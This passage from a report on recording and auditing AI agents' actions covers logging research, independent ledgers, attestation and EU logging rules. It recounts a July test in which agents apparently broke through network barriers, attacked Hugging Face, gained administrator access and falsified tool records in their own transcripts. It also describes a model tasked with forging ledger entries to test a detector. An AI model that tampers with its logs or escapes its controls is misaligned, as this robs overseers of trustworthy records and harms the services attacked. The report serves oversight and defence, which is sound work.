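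A sufficiently skilful falsification might leave no sign in the transcript. Wijk and colleagues think this unlikely because the tests they found were far less skilful, and they would have expected to see attempts of intermediate quality as well. They also saw no messages announcing a success, though they did not search for them thoroughly. This argument is fairly convincing for a project that agents discussed on a shared board, but weaker for any agent that did not share its method.

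### Hugging Face's evidence

A critic can fairly object that nobody can prove the transcripts are complete or unaltered. OpenAI supplied all of them and chose the period they cover, and its statement that it did not redact them is also a self-report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later.

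OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By then, agents had gained administrator access to the machines that ran it, so they could have changed or deleted messages before the copy was made. Wijk and colleagues consider this unlikely, because agents had little reason to do it and the attempts the team saw had failed. The team had no transcripts from the days when agents gained this access.

But Hugging Face had its own evidence. It announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected its agents to it. Four days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and other credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these during its own response. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. The transcripts also show agents losing access at about the time Hugging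 Face reports shutting them out.

| Record | Who held it | What it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | OpenAI | What the agents wrote and, for the most part, what they did | Some false tool records and missing stretches |
| Copy of the message board | OpenAI | What the agents told one another | Agents could have changed it before OpenAI made the copy |
| Hugging Face's investigation | Hugging Face | That the break-in happened and where it came from | It does not cover what happened inside OpenAI's test |

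This is good evidence that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack and that the transcripts are broadly right about when it ended. It can't confirm the number of falsified transcripts, because Hugging Face couldn't see the commands that agents ran inside OpenAI's test. The agents also had administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems, and might have been able to interfere with logs there as well.

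### OpenAI's account

The two reports, both published on 26 August, appear to disagree about whether the tampering worked. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in transcripts OpenAI had given them, and they guess that a grader checking for cheating would have used the same kind of transcript.

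Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a separate record that the agents had not affected, but OpenAI does not specify which logs it means. Both statements could also be true if OpenAI had not observed the cases that the investigators found. This is less likely, because OpenAI reviewed drafts of their report before publication. If there was no separate record, OpenAI's statement is wrong.

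OpenAI stopped the tests after a security tool, rather than a transcript, alerted it on 19 July to unusual requests to the systems that control access to its research machines. A similar tool had raised an alarm on 27 June, and staff traced that activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using an improvised message board. The record was correct, but the people on call wrongly advised that the activity did not need to be stopped.

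OpenAI concludes that companies should assume models may attack the control environment, the systems that restrict and watch them. It recommends several independent controls, so that an attacker must get past all of them. The software that records an agent's actions is part of that environment because monitors and investigators depend on it. This software needs the same protection as the network barriers that the agents got through in July, and there should be a second record that remains reliable if the software fails.

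## Records that the agent's own software does not write, 2026

Dai and colleagues built a second record of this kind and tested how much it reveals. They also tested the easier alternative of reading the harness's own record more carefully.

Many people who test agents now depend on reading logs. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators cannot tell from a passing score whether an agent fixed a fault or copied the fix from somewhere, so they have to check the log. This argument depends on the log being accurate.

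### What a careful reader can tell

Dai's team had five harnesses each run fourteen small coding tasks twice, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent's model. They then gave the records of these 140 runs to three other models, one run at a time, along with the failing test's output from before the run and the final code changes. Each model had to name the fault that the agent had been working on.

Claude Sonnet 5 named the fault in 91 per cent of the runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74 per cent. None of them named it in more than 17 per cent when given only the finished code.

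The readers were much worse at judging their own evidence. They had to quote the passages behind each answer and mark those that rested on more than the agent's own words. Gemini marked 96 per cent of its quotations this way, but a fixed rule that identified each passage's source agreed for only 41 per cent. Sonnet 5 came closest to the rule, marking 87 per cent where the rule agreed for 69 per cent. Even the rule's figures are generous, because it accepted tool output that the harness itself had filed.

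The team next altered 115 records, removing, changing or adding one entry in each. They refined these alterations until a model that saw both versions side by side picked the altered one only 57.5 per cent of the time. Each reader saw a single version and had to decide whether anyone had altered it.

| Reader | Altered records it called altered | Clean records it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
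| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Suppose one record in ten has been altered. A warning from Sonnet 5 raises the chance of alteration from 10 per cent to about 51 per cent. A warning from Gemini raises it only to about 18 per cent, because Gemini gives so many false alarms. If Sonnet 5 finds nothing wrong, the chance falls only to about 6 per cent.

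Missing entries were especially hard to detect. The team asked two of the models whether the records from the falsified aider runs were faithful. Sonnet 5 judged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply to be unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest records. DeepSeek judged 8 of the 14 to be unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 honest records.

Both models did better with the invented sentence, which reported a successful test run that appeared nowhere else in the record. Sonnet 5 objected to it in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11. But when the team had earlier asked Sonnet 5 only what happened in the run, it quoted the sentence as the agent's own report every time.

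### A ledger outside the harness

To carry out a task, a harness has to exchange text with the model and start programs or change files. Dai's team recorded both kinds of activity in a ledger, a log that the harness does not write. A proxy, a program that relays messages, copied every request to the model and every reply. Another process recorded each program that started and each file that changed. Later versions also recorded each program's exit code, the number it returns to signal success or failure.

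A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record. Entries found only in the ledger are omissions from the record, and entries found only in the record are fabrications.

Suppose an agent is repairing the nightly backup job, and the ledger and the record each have four entries.

| Entry | In the ledger | In the harness's record |
|---|---|---|
| The model asks to run the backup | Yes | Yes |
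| The tool returns "upload failed" | Yes | No |
| The model changes the storage address | Yes | Yes |
| The model writes "address corrected" | Yes | Yes |
| The model writes "second upload succeeded" | No | Yes |

The record looks like that of an ordinary repair, and counting its entries would not reveal the changes, since both accounts have four. Comparing the two accounts shows that the harness left out the failed upload and added a success that the model never reported. If the harness had changed an entry instead, the new wording would also have counted as an addition.

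To prepare real records, the team wrote a rule of 15 to 26 lines of code for each harness's format to split the records into entries. They also exempted some text that never passes between harness and model in its recorded form, such as tool output that the harness shortens before sending.

### Tests on new records

An auditor has to judge a record without seeing the original. In the first test under these conditions, the checks flagged 109 of 115 altered records from runs driven by DeepSeek. They also flagged 37 of the 115 clean records when the team used only the exemptions it had named beforehand. Further exemptions reduced the 37 to one, but the team wrote some of them after reading these records.

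Dai and colleagues therefore fixed every rule in advance and ran three of the harnesses again, this time with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The checks detected 64 of the 66 altered records. They raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records, although the comparison found real omissions in 15 of them, all from SWE-agent.

The checks flagged every clean record when the team compared it with the ledger of a different run, so the rules were not too lenient to find anything. Still, 84 records is a modest sample. A true false-alarm rate of 3.5 per cent would produce no false alarms in a sample that size about one time in twenty. The team later added the other two harnesses under the same rules, and the checks flagged 52 of their 56 altered records with no false alarms.

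The ledger needs at least 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checks. In practice it took 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the team kept each version.

Stoll's printouts were hard to falsify but took a lot of work to interpret. The sandbox's own capture of a run was easier to use. Sonnet 5 named the fault in 86 per cent of runs when given this capture, compared with 91 per cent when given the harness's record. The capture was not entirely independent, though, because it included what the harness had printed on the screen.

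Readers who had the ledger as well as the record were no better at naming the fault. Most of what they quoted from the ledger was the agent's own words, and a ledger can show only that the agent wrote them. The ledger was mainly useful for the mechanical comparison.

### If the harness or the model can get around the ledger

The adversary in these tests is the harness. The team assumes that the harness cannot write to the ledger or reach the model except through the proxy, and that whoever runs the sandbox is honest.

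During the GPT-5.5 runs, separate database accounts and a closed network enforced the first two conditions, and no outside connection succeeded. In earlier runs, the harnesses had inherited the ledger's connection details and could have added their own rows, but none of the five did.

A harness could also give the model the same false information that it puts in the record. The team tested this by changing failed test results into passes before they reached the model or the record. The false results then entered the ledger too, as part of the text sent to the model. But the ledger also contained the test program's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide. None of the 14 control runs produced a false alarm.

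The ledger has less information about a run's last tool output, because the harness never sends it back to the model. The exit code may be the only outside evidence of what that output contained. The checks missed two alterations in the GPT-5.5 runs, and one of them was to a run's last tool output.

The model could also be an adversary. If an agent can write to the ledger, agreement between the ledger and the record proves little, because both may contain the same false entry. Agents got through OpenAI's network barriers in July, so operators need to test whether agents can reach the ledger.

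A copy that somebody else holds offers some protection. OpenAI had stored its own copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, OpenAI returned copies of only 72 and 74 per cent of the calls.

An agent might also act through a channel that neither the ledger nor the harness records. The event is then missing from both L and R, so comparing them shows no difference and the run looks honest.

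The team tested the check against one deliberate attacker. They gave a model the rules and the ledger's contents and asked it to add a false entry to each of 100 records, in two rounds of 50. The original check caught 65 of the false entries, and the 35 it missed all exploited the same weakness. After the first round, the team repaired a stricter version of the check, which then caught all 50 false entries in the second round. The stricter version also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness, while the original flagged none.

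No training had rewarded this attacker for getting past the check. Over many scored attempts, Cundy and Gleave's models found lies that their detector missed, and a model trained against this check might find another weakness in the same way. Each run was also limited to seven minutes, which left little chance for a long campaign like the one in July.

### Five places to keep a record

Dai's ledger combined the model's traffic with a record of activity on the machine. Other researchers put the independent record in different places, each of which covers different events.

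| Place | What it can record | What it misses | Whom readers have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Text sent to and from the model | What the tools did | The provider |
| Tool gateway | Calls that pass through it | Actions that go around it | Usually the agent's operator |
| Operating system | Programs, files and connections on one machine | What happens on other machines | Whoever administers the machine |
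| Affected service | Requests that reach the service | Everything the agent does elsewhere | The service's owner |
| Attested hardware | Which software ran | Whether that software's entries are true | The hardware's maker |

The model provider already receives all the text, so keeping a copy doesn't expose it to anyone new and costs little beyond storage. But the provider isn't always separate from the operator. OpenAI was both in the July tests, so its copies of the model's traffic would not have been independent of the company under investigation. A company that runs an open model on its own machines is also both provider and operator.

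### Tool gateways

A tool gateway is a program that sits between an agent and its tools, and every call is supposed to pass through it. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes one that runs separately from the agent and signs a receipt for each call. The receipt records the tool's name and arguments, whether the call ran and succeeded, and the time. It includes only a hash of the output to keep the output private, but the arguments can still reveal a lot. The gateway does not sign the model's prose.

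*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for such systems, also requires receipts for actions that the system refuses or postpones. Each receipt must identify the person the agent is working for and include the context that had built up when the system decided. These details would help an investigator, but they make the receipts sensitive.

Even a gateway that follows this specification would have missed SWE-agent's dropped tool calls, because SWE-agent rejects the model's reply before any call leaves the harness for the gateway. The proxy found the missing calls because it sits between the harness and the model.

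Signing receipts takes very little time. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports that all its checks on a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds on a laptop, or about 0.02 per cent of a one-second model call. The developers did not measure performance under heavy load. In their test, entries could also be deleted from the end of the log without detection.

A receipt's reliability also depends on who controls the signing key. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) has the agent's own runtime sign the receipts. The model cannot access the key, so if it falsely claims to have searched a mailbox, the missing receipt exposes the claim. However, a faulty or dishonest runtime could still sign a false receipt.

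A separate gateway removes that weakness, but it usually belongs to the agent's operator. *Notarized Agents* (2026) reviews several signing systems and finds this arrangement in most of them. One product, Pipelock, runs its signer outside the agent's process, but signing by an independent third party is listed only as a future plan.

### The operating system

A harness can leave a command out of its log, but the command still has to go through the operating system to start a program or open a file. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to record an agent from outside the agent's own software. It does so with eBPF, which runs small, restricted programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system.

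AgentSight collects the agent's activity on the machine and its exchanges with the model, which it reads in unencrypted form. To work out which exchange led to which action, it looks for programs that the agent started, actions that closely followed a reply, and file names or commands that appear in both the exchange and the action. This partly solves the problem Holmwood had with hundreds of unlabelled events. In one test, AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37 and traced an attack from a web page the agent had read to the file the agent sent out.

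AgentSight made three coding tasks 2.9 per cent slower on average. It follows only the agent's own process and the programs descended from it, and it looks for actions within half a second of the model's reply. If an agent writes a backup script at noon and schedules it for one in the morning, the operating system's scheduler starts the script long after the agent has finished, so AgentSight cannot connect the script's actions to the agent.

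*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a label to each exchange with the model. When the agent writes a file, the file gets the label, and so does any program that later opens it. In two case studies, AgentLoupe traced delayed actions back to the exchange that caused them.

The two systems slowed the same tasks by similar or moderately different amounts.

| Task | AgentSight | AgentLoupe |
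|---|---|---|
| Exploring a software project | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 1.7% | 7.7% |

These figures are averages of five runs, so small differences between them mean little. For example, AgentLoupe with its labels switched off appeared to make compiling 0.1 per cent faster than using no recorder.

Labels can spread to unrelated activity or fail to follow a real connection, so an investigator could blame the wrong exchange. Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often either error occurs.

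Both systems capture prompts and replies in readable form, so their records may include customer data or passwords the agent came across. Both systems also depend on the kernel. An agent that gained administrator privileges might be able to switch off the recorder, like the clandestine user in the 1980 report, although Zheng and colleagues describe the kernel boundary as tamper-proof.

### The affected service

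The service that an agent acts on can keep its own record of the agent's actions. *Notarized Agents* proposes that the service sign a receipt for each action. For the backup job, the storage service would sign a list of the files it had received, and neither the agent nor its operator could alter the list without detection.

In July, Hugging Face's evidence provided a record that the agent's own software had not written, although it came from an investigation rather than from signed receipts. A service already receives the agent's request, so a receipt need not expose much more information. But the company running the service would have to issue the receipts, and it may have no reason to help the agent's operator. A service that has been broken into may also no longer have reliable records. A receipt from the storage service would show that a file had arrived, but not that anyone could restore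 the database from it.

### Attested hardware

A valid signature shows which key signed a record, but not what software was using the key. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) gives the example of an operator that promises to run an audited model and then replaces it or turns off a safety filter. The operator's records could still be correctly signed and well formed.

Some processors have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area where the rest of the machine cannot change the running code or read its data. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that such hardware can also produce cryptographic proof of which code is running, which is called remote attestation. Someone elsewhere can use that proof to check that the code is the version they expected.

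*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) applies this to a complete agent. Its platform, Omega, measures the agent's code, its model, the rules it operates under, the user's input and the result. The user receives a report covering all of them. To save time, Omega measures only the components added since the last measurement.

Attestation identifies the software but does not show that its records are accurate. An attested copy of SWE-agent would still drop tool calls, and an attested version B of the backup job would still write its success line too early. Attestation is more useful for the recorder than for the agent, because it can show that the operator has not secretly replaced the program that writes the ledger.

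*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that runs a whole model this way for safety benchmarks. It was slow and expensive because it had to run a compressed model on ordinary processors. The paper estimates that a production version on suitable graphics chips might have an overhead as small as five times. A recorder does far less computation than a language model, so attesting only the recorder should cost much less.

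Users of the prototype also had to trust the hardware's vendor, Amazon Web Services. Running the same test on several vendors' hardware would let each user decide which result to trust. But it would put the confidential model and test data in more places, and a flaw in any vendor's hardware could leak them.

### HANSARD and records from several organisations

No single place in this list covers everything an agent does. In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose a system, which they have not built, that combines several. It would place a recorder, which they call a witness, at each of five points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, writes to an agent's memory, and delegation of work from one agent to another.

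Each witness keeps its signing key in a trusted execution environment and numbers its entries to expose deletions. As with syslog's sequence numbers, an action that avoids all five points leaves no gap in the numbering. HANSARD therefore requires the operator to sign and publish, before the system starts, a list of the channels that are recorded and the known channels that are not. An investigator can then tell a record that was never kept from one that has disappeared.

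To protect confidential material, each organisation publishes only the root of a Merkle tree of its entries. It reveals the entries only when a legal process requires it, with a proof that they belong to the tree. The roots are small enough to keep for years, even if the organisation deletes the entries earlier.

Sardianos and colleagues also consider a dishonest recorder, which they argue nobody can defeat within a single organisation. A record from another organisation can only expose a contradiction, for instance when a tool provider's log contains a request that the operator's log lacks. They therefore limit what investigators may claim from each level of evidence.

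| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| An account pieced together from patterns in the log | Ideas to investigate |
| A sealed record from one witness, with proofs of integrity and completeness for its channels | A description of what was recorded |
| The same record, with replays in which investigators remove an event or an agent | A claim about what caused the harm |
| All of this, with independent witnesses in other organisations | A claim that names a responsible person or company |

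Replays are needed because several agents may be able to cause the same harm. About 700 agents joined the July attack, and removing any one of them would probably have changed nothing. Let v(S) be the fall in the probability of harm when investigators replay events without a group of agents S, and let A be all the agents. HANSARD compares the effect of removing everyone with the effects of removing each agent alone:

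ρ = (v(A) − Σ v({a})) / v(A).

Suppose two agents could each have deleted a database on their own. Removing either one would not have prevented the deletion, but removing both would have, so ρ = (1 − 0 − 0)/1 = 1. If the deletion had required both agents, removing either would have prevented it, so ρ = (1 − 1 − 1)/1 = −1. A value near 1 means that the group caused the harm but no individual agent was decisive.

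A high value does not show that anyone spread the work out to avoid blame, because a company that keeps spare agents for reliability would also get one. Replays may also be impossible if the provider of a commercial model changes it without notice. Sardianos and colleagues leave both problems to later research, as well as whether it is practical for a busy company to record all five points.

In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) proposes that organisations limit the overhead of sealing by publishing the hashes of important events immediately, such as a human approval or a change of access rights, and sealing routine messages in batches. The July attack prompted the proposal. Brömme acknowledges that a compromised system could replace an event before anyone hashed it.

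The false tool records in July were already false when they were written, so publishing hashes would not have exposed them. An outside list of the commands that ran could have exposed the records that showed a different command, as long as the agents could not reach the list. For the records that showed a false output, investigators would also have needed an outside copy of the output.

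## What logging rules require and which claims a log can settle, 2026

Dai's team chose to keep a second record of their agents' work. The European Union's AI Act will require many AI systems to keep logs, but its logging rule doesn't require a record written by anyone outside the system.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI built into products such as medical devices. These systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people recognise when a system has become risky or has changed substantially, and help its maker and users monitor it. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Those logs must record the start and end of each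 use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers* lists the same minimum for the companies that supply these systems. A deployer that kept only the minimum could delete a 4 March entry in early September.

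None of this applies yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for the stand-alone high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products covered by Annex I begin on 2 August 2028. Whether an AI agent is covered depends on its use, so many coding agents may never have to comply.

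### Three unfinished standards

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail that Article 12 leaves open, but the three relevant drafts were all unfinished in September 2026.

| Draft | Stage in September 2026 | Who writes the record |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging | Final draft | The published scope names no writer |
| prEN 18229-1, its European counterpart | Under approval | The AI system must be able to record events itself |
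| AI Identity Management System (AIMS), an internet draft | First working-group version | An authorization server issues permissions, but there is no named second writer for the agent's actions |

National standards bodies voted on an earlier version of ISO/IEC's draft *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) between November 2025 and February 2026. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, describes the draft's scope as common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) explains that the international text supplies the technical content and the European one connects it to the EU's AI Act. Once the EU cites the European standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

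The European Committee for Standardization's draft *prEN 18229-1* defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which is more than a hash chain can establish. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, so a backup that failed to run would count. But it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how a system worked from the logs that the system generated. An authority that used only those logs would be relying on the system's own record of its behaviour. If the harm could be irreversible, the draft requires logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and find its cause, which might take much longer than six months.

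AIMS is an Internet Engineering Task Force draft. In April 2026, *AI Identity* described it as an individual submission with unfinished security sections, but by September a working group had adopted it. Software that implements it must keep tamper-evident audit records, but the draft creates no legal duty. Its minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not the details of that action. A log with only those fields would show that the agent had sent an email, but not to whom.

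### Making a claim checkable

A company that meets all these requirements may still be unable to prove what it tells its customers. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable when four things are fixed before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and period covered
- the records needed, which the auditor must be able to obtain from named writers
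- the rule for deciding

"Our agent is safe" fails this test before an auditor opens a single log.

The approach comes from professional auditing, in which an auditor first asks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable. Auditors also distinguish completeness, meaning that every event was recorded, from occurrence, meaning that the recorded events happened. Zhao applies these tests to agents and allows three verdicts. A claim that every action met a policy is contradicted if the records establish one violation. It is supported if they show that every action was captured and met the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

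### Four emails in March

Zhao illustrates the method with an invented case. A firm's document agent can read one folder, summarise it and email documents. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". The statement doesn't specify a policy version, period or record, so Zhao rewrites it to say that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7.

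P-7 requires a grant for each of these emails. A grant is a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out. Three separate systems keep records: the agent writes its own log, the authorization server records grants, and the mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, records deliveries.

The auditor first looks at the agent's configuration, which lets the agent email any address but does not show what it did in March. The gateway shows four emails, while the agent's log has entries for three.

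| Email | Agent's log | Authorization server's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names a grant | A person approved that grant for the same recipient and attachment | Met the policy |
| tx-23 | Has only a confirmation from the agent's own chat window | No grant | Violated the policy |
| tx-31 | Names no grant | Entries for that hour are lost | Undecidable |
| Fourth email | No entry | No grant | Undecidable |

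For tx-19, the server recorded the approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later. The email met the policy, but none of the records can show whether the person read the attachment.

The violation in tx-23 is less obvious. Someone using the user's account may well have clicked to confirm the email, so the firm's original sentence could be true of tx-23. But AIMS states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization", and P-7 requires a grant. Rewriting a claim so that an auditor can check it may therefore change whether it is true.

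A grant for tx-31 may have been in the part of the server's log that was lost when the firm moved its storage. Because a missing record does not show that no grant was made, the auditor does not call the email a violation and reports the lost log as a separate fault in record-keeping. If the lost hour came before the tx-23 email went out, a grant for that email might also have been in the lost log, and the finding against it would no longer hold.

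The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it still verifies even though it has no entry for the fourth email. The agent may have sent that email without logging it, or a person may have used the same account. If the agent sent it, the agent violated P-7, but an email sent by a person falls outside the claim. The gateway could settle the question by recording which program sent each message.

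The email tx-23 contradicts the whole March claim, which would be undecidable without it. Zhao has not tested the method on real records but proposes to do so by planting known violations, deleting some of the evidence and counting the correct verdicts.

### Why the agent's log cannot support the claim

Zhao also proves that a better way of reading the agent's log would not help. A decision rule is sound if it declares a claim supported only when the claim is true, and contradicted only when it is false. If the log shows two emails, a and b, both with valid grants, at least two histories are possible.

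In history h₁, the agent sent only a and b, so the claim is true. In history h₂, it also sent c without a grant and left c out of the log, so the claim is false. Write R(h) for the records that a history leaves and V for the rule that turns records into a verdict. The two histories leave the same log, so

R(h₁) = R(h₂), and therefore V(R(h₁)) = V(R(h₂)).

"Supported" would be wrong for h₂, and "contradicted" would be wrong for h₁. A sound rule can only return "undecidable".

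Suppose that, whatever happened, the agent could have taken one more violating action without changing any independent record that the rule reads. If the claim is false, "supported" is wrong. If the claim is true, adding the hidden action gives a second history with the same records in which the claim is false, so "supported" would be wrong there. A sound rule can therefore never return "supported" for this claim.

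Signatures and checkpoints of the agent's own entries don't change this, because they cover a and b in both histories. Zhao cites the falsified aider logs, and Dai's outside ledger flagged all 28 of them.

The same argument applies to approvals. If only the agent's interface records them, the records can be the same whether or not a person approved an email.

Contradicting the claim takes much less evidence than confirming it, because hidden emails cannot undo a violation. The gateway shows that tx-23 went out, the agent's entry shows that the agent sent it, and the server log, which is complete, contains no grant for it. Any history consistent with these records includes a violation, whatever else the agent did.

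The proof sets a high standard, since a sound rule can never be wrong. Auditors usually accept some risk of error and check samples, an approach Zhao does not cover. Suppose the gateway recorded only a random fifth of outgoing emails. It would miss a single hidden email 80 per cent of the time, so it could not show that there were none. But it would miss all of twenty hidden emails only about 1 per cent of the time (0.8²⁰), so finding none in the sample would be good evidence that there were not many.

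### If the assumptions fail

The model assumes that independent writers are accurate and that neither the agent nor the team running it controls them. Dropping this assumption only adds possible histories, so it doesn't make the agent's log more useful. If we couldn't use a rule to declare the claim supported before, we still can't.

Findings of violation become weaker, because if the authorization server can lose a grant without leaving a gap, tx-23 may have had a grant that was lost. The server and gateway logs also come from the same firm as the agent, exported by its identity team and IT department. They offer some protection against a faulty agent, but less against a firm whose departments work together to mislead an auditor. A record from the recipient's mail server would help guard against that.

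The model also treats an approval from a signed-in account as the account holder's own. An agent with access to the account might approve its own email, and the server would then accurately record an approval that no person gave. This is a realistic concern because the agents in the July attack had obtained passwords and other credentials.

Zhao also assumes that the agent and its team may leave out actions but never invent them. Real agents do invent entries, as the false tool records from July showed. For emails, an auditor would catch most invented entries by comparing the logs in both directions. A false reference to a grant would have no match at the server, and an entry for an email nobody sent would have no match at the gateway.

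The assumption matters more when the agent's entry is the only evidence for a claim. The finding against tx-23 relies on the agent's log to show that the agent, rather than a person using the account, sent the email. An agent would seldom gain from a false confession, but Campbell's burglars did. If the gateway recorded which program sent the email, the auditor would not need the confession.

### What other claims need

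Zhao applies the same questions to six claims that companies often make about their agents.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent is the documented one | Identifiers for the model, tools and controls that match the versions in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the controls around it |
| Every external action is logged | An independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action avoided every recorded path |
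| A person approves every external transmission | A grant that covers each action and its details | What the person understood |
| The agent follows a policy | The policy text in force and the records for the two claims above | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| The logs are complete and tamper-proof | A checkpoint held by another party and a record the agent does not write | Whether the log is tamper-proof, and events with no second record |
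| An evaluation shows that the agent catches excessive privileges | Named versions, separate results for each data source, a simple comparison and a repeat run | Whether the result applies to a new deployment |

The last claim shows that a correct figure can still support very little. Zhao reran CatchBench, a test of methods for detecting agents with more access than their task requires, on 1,187 configurations from six sources. One set of rules had an F₁ score of 0.654 overall, but its scores on individual sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961.

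Flagging every configuration already scores between 0.154 and 0.763. If a share p of the configurations has too much access, this crude method gets

F₁ = 2p / (1 + p),

so those scores correspond to shares of about 8 and 62 per cent. The rules beat it on four sources and did slightly worse on the other two. On one source, a method that looked only at the order of the declarations scored a perfect 1, which reflects how the test's makers had built that data. A buyer who saw only 0.654 would learn none of this.

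### How much should the law require?

The asymmetry between the verdicts supports broad logging duties, even though the proof may seem to weaken the case for them. One reliable entry can expose a violation, and nobody knows beforehand which entry an investigator will need. The auditor needed three sets of logs to reach a finding on tx-23.

Some people want the duties to go further. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly argues that an organisation chart is not enough to prove human oversight. It says firms should name a reviewer and record that person's authority,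 the conditions for stepping in and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

Cost is one objection. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the duties, acknowledges a heavier compliance burden than expected. But it attributes that burden to late standards and late preparations by national governments, so it provides little evidence that logging itself is too expensive. A second record adds to the cost, but firms could limit the added cost by recording only consequential actions in it, such as payments or emails to outsiders.

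Privacy is a harder problem because more detailed logs are often better evidence. Article 12 requires biometric systems to record the input that led to a match, which may be an image of someone's face. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats the six-month minimum as a legal baseline for planning how long to keep logs. Zhao suggests limiting the second record to the fields the decision rule needs, and restricting who can access it and how long it is kept. The auditor can check P-7 with the attachment's hash, so the gateway can keep that instead of the document. It must still keep the recipient's address, which the auditor needs to match the email to its grant.

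The objection I find strongest is false assurance.

Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events, but it doesn't require anyone to check the entries against another source. A deployer can therefore comply with a log as uninformative as version B's success line. Customers may then take "compliant logging" as proof that the agent behaved well.

Penalties can give a deployer a reason to lose its logs. Suppose the fine is €100,000 for a proven violation and €20,000 for a missing log. A deployer that finds a violation in its log would save €80,000 by losing the log. Raising the second fine to €100,000 would remove that gain, but it would punish a firm that lost its records in a storage move as heavily as one that deleted them on purpose. If another organisation holds a copy, regulators can keep the fine for a lost log low, because losing the deployer's copy no longer hides the violation.
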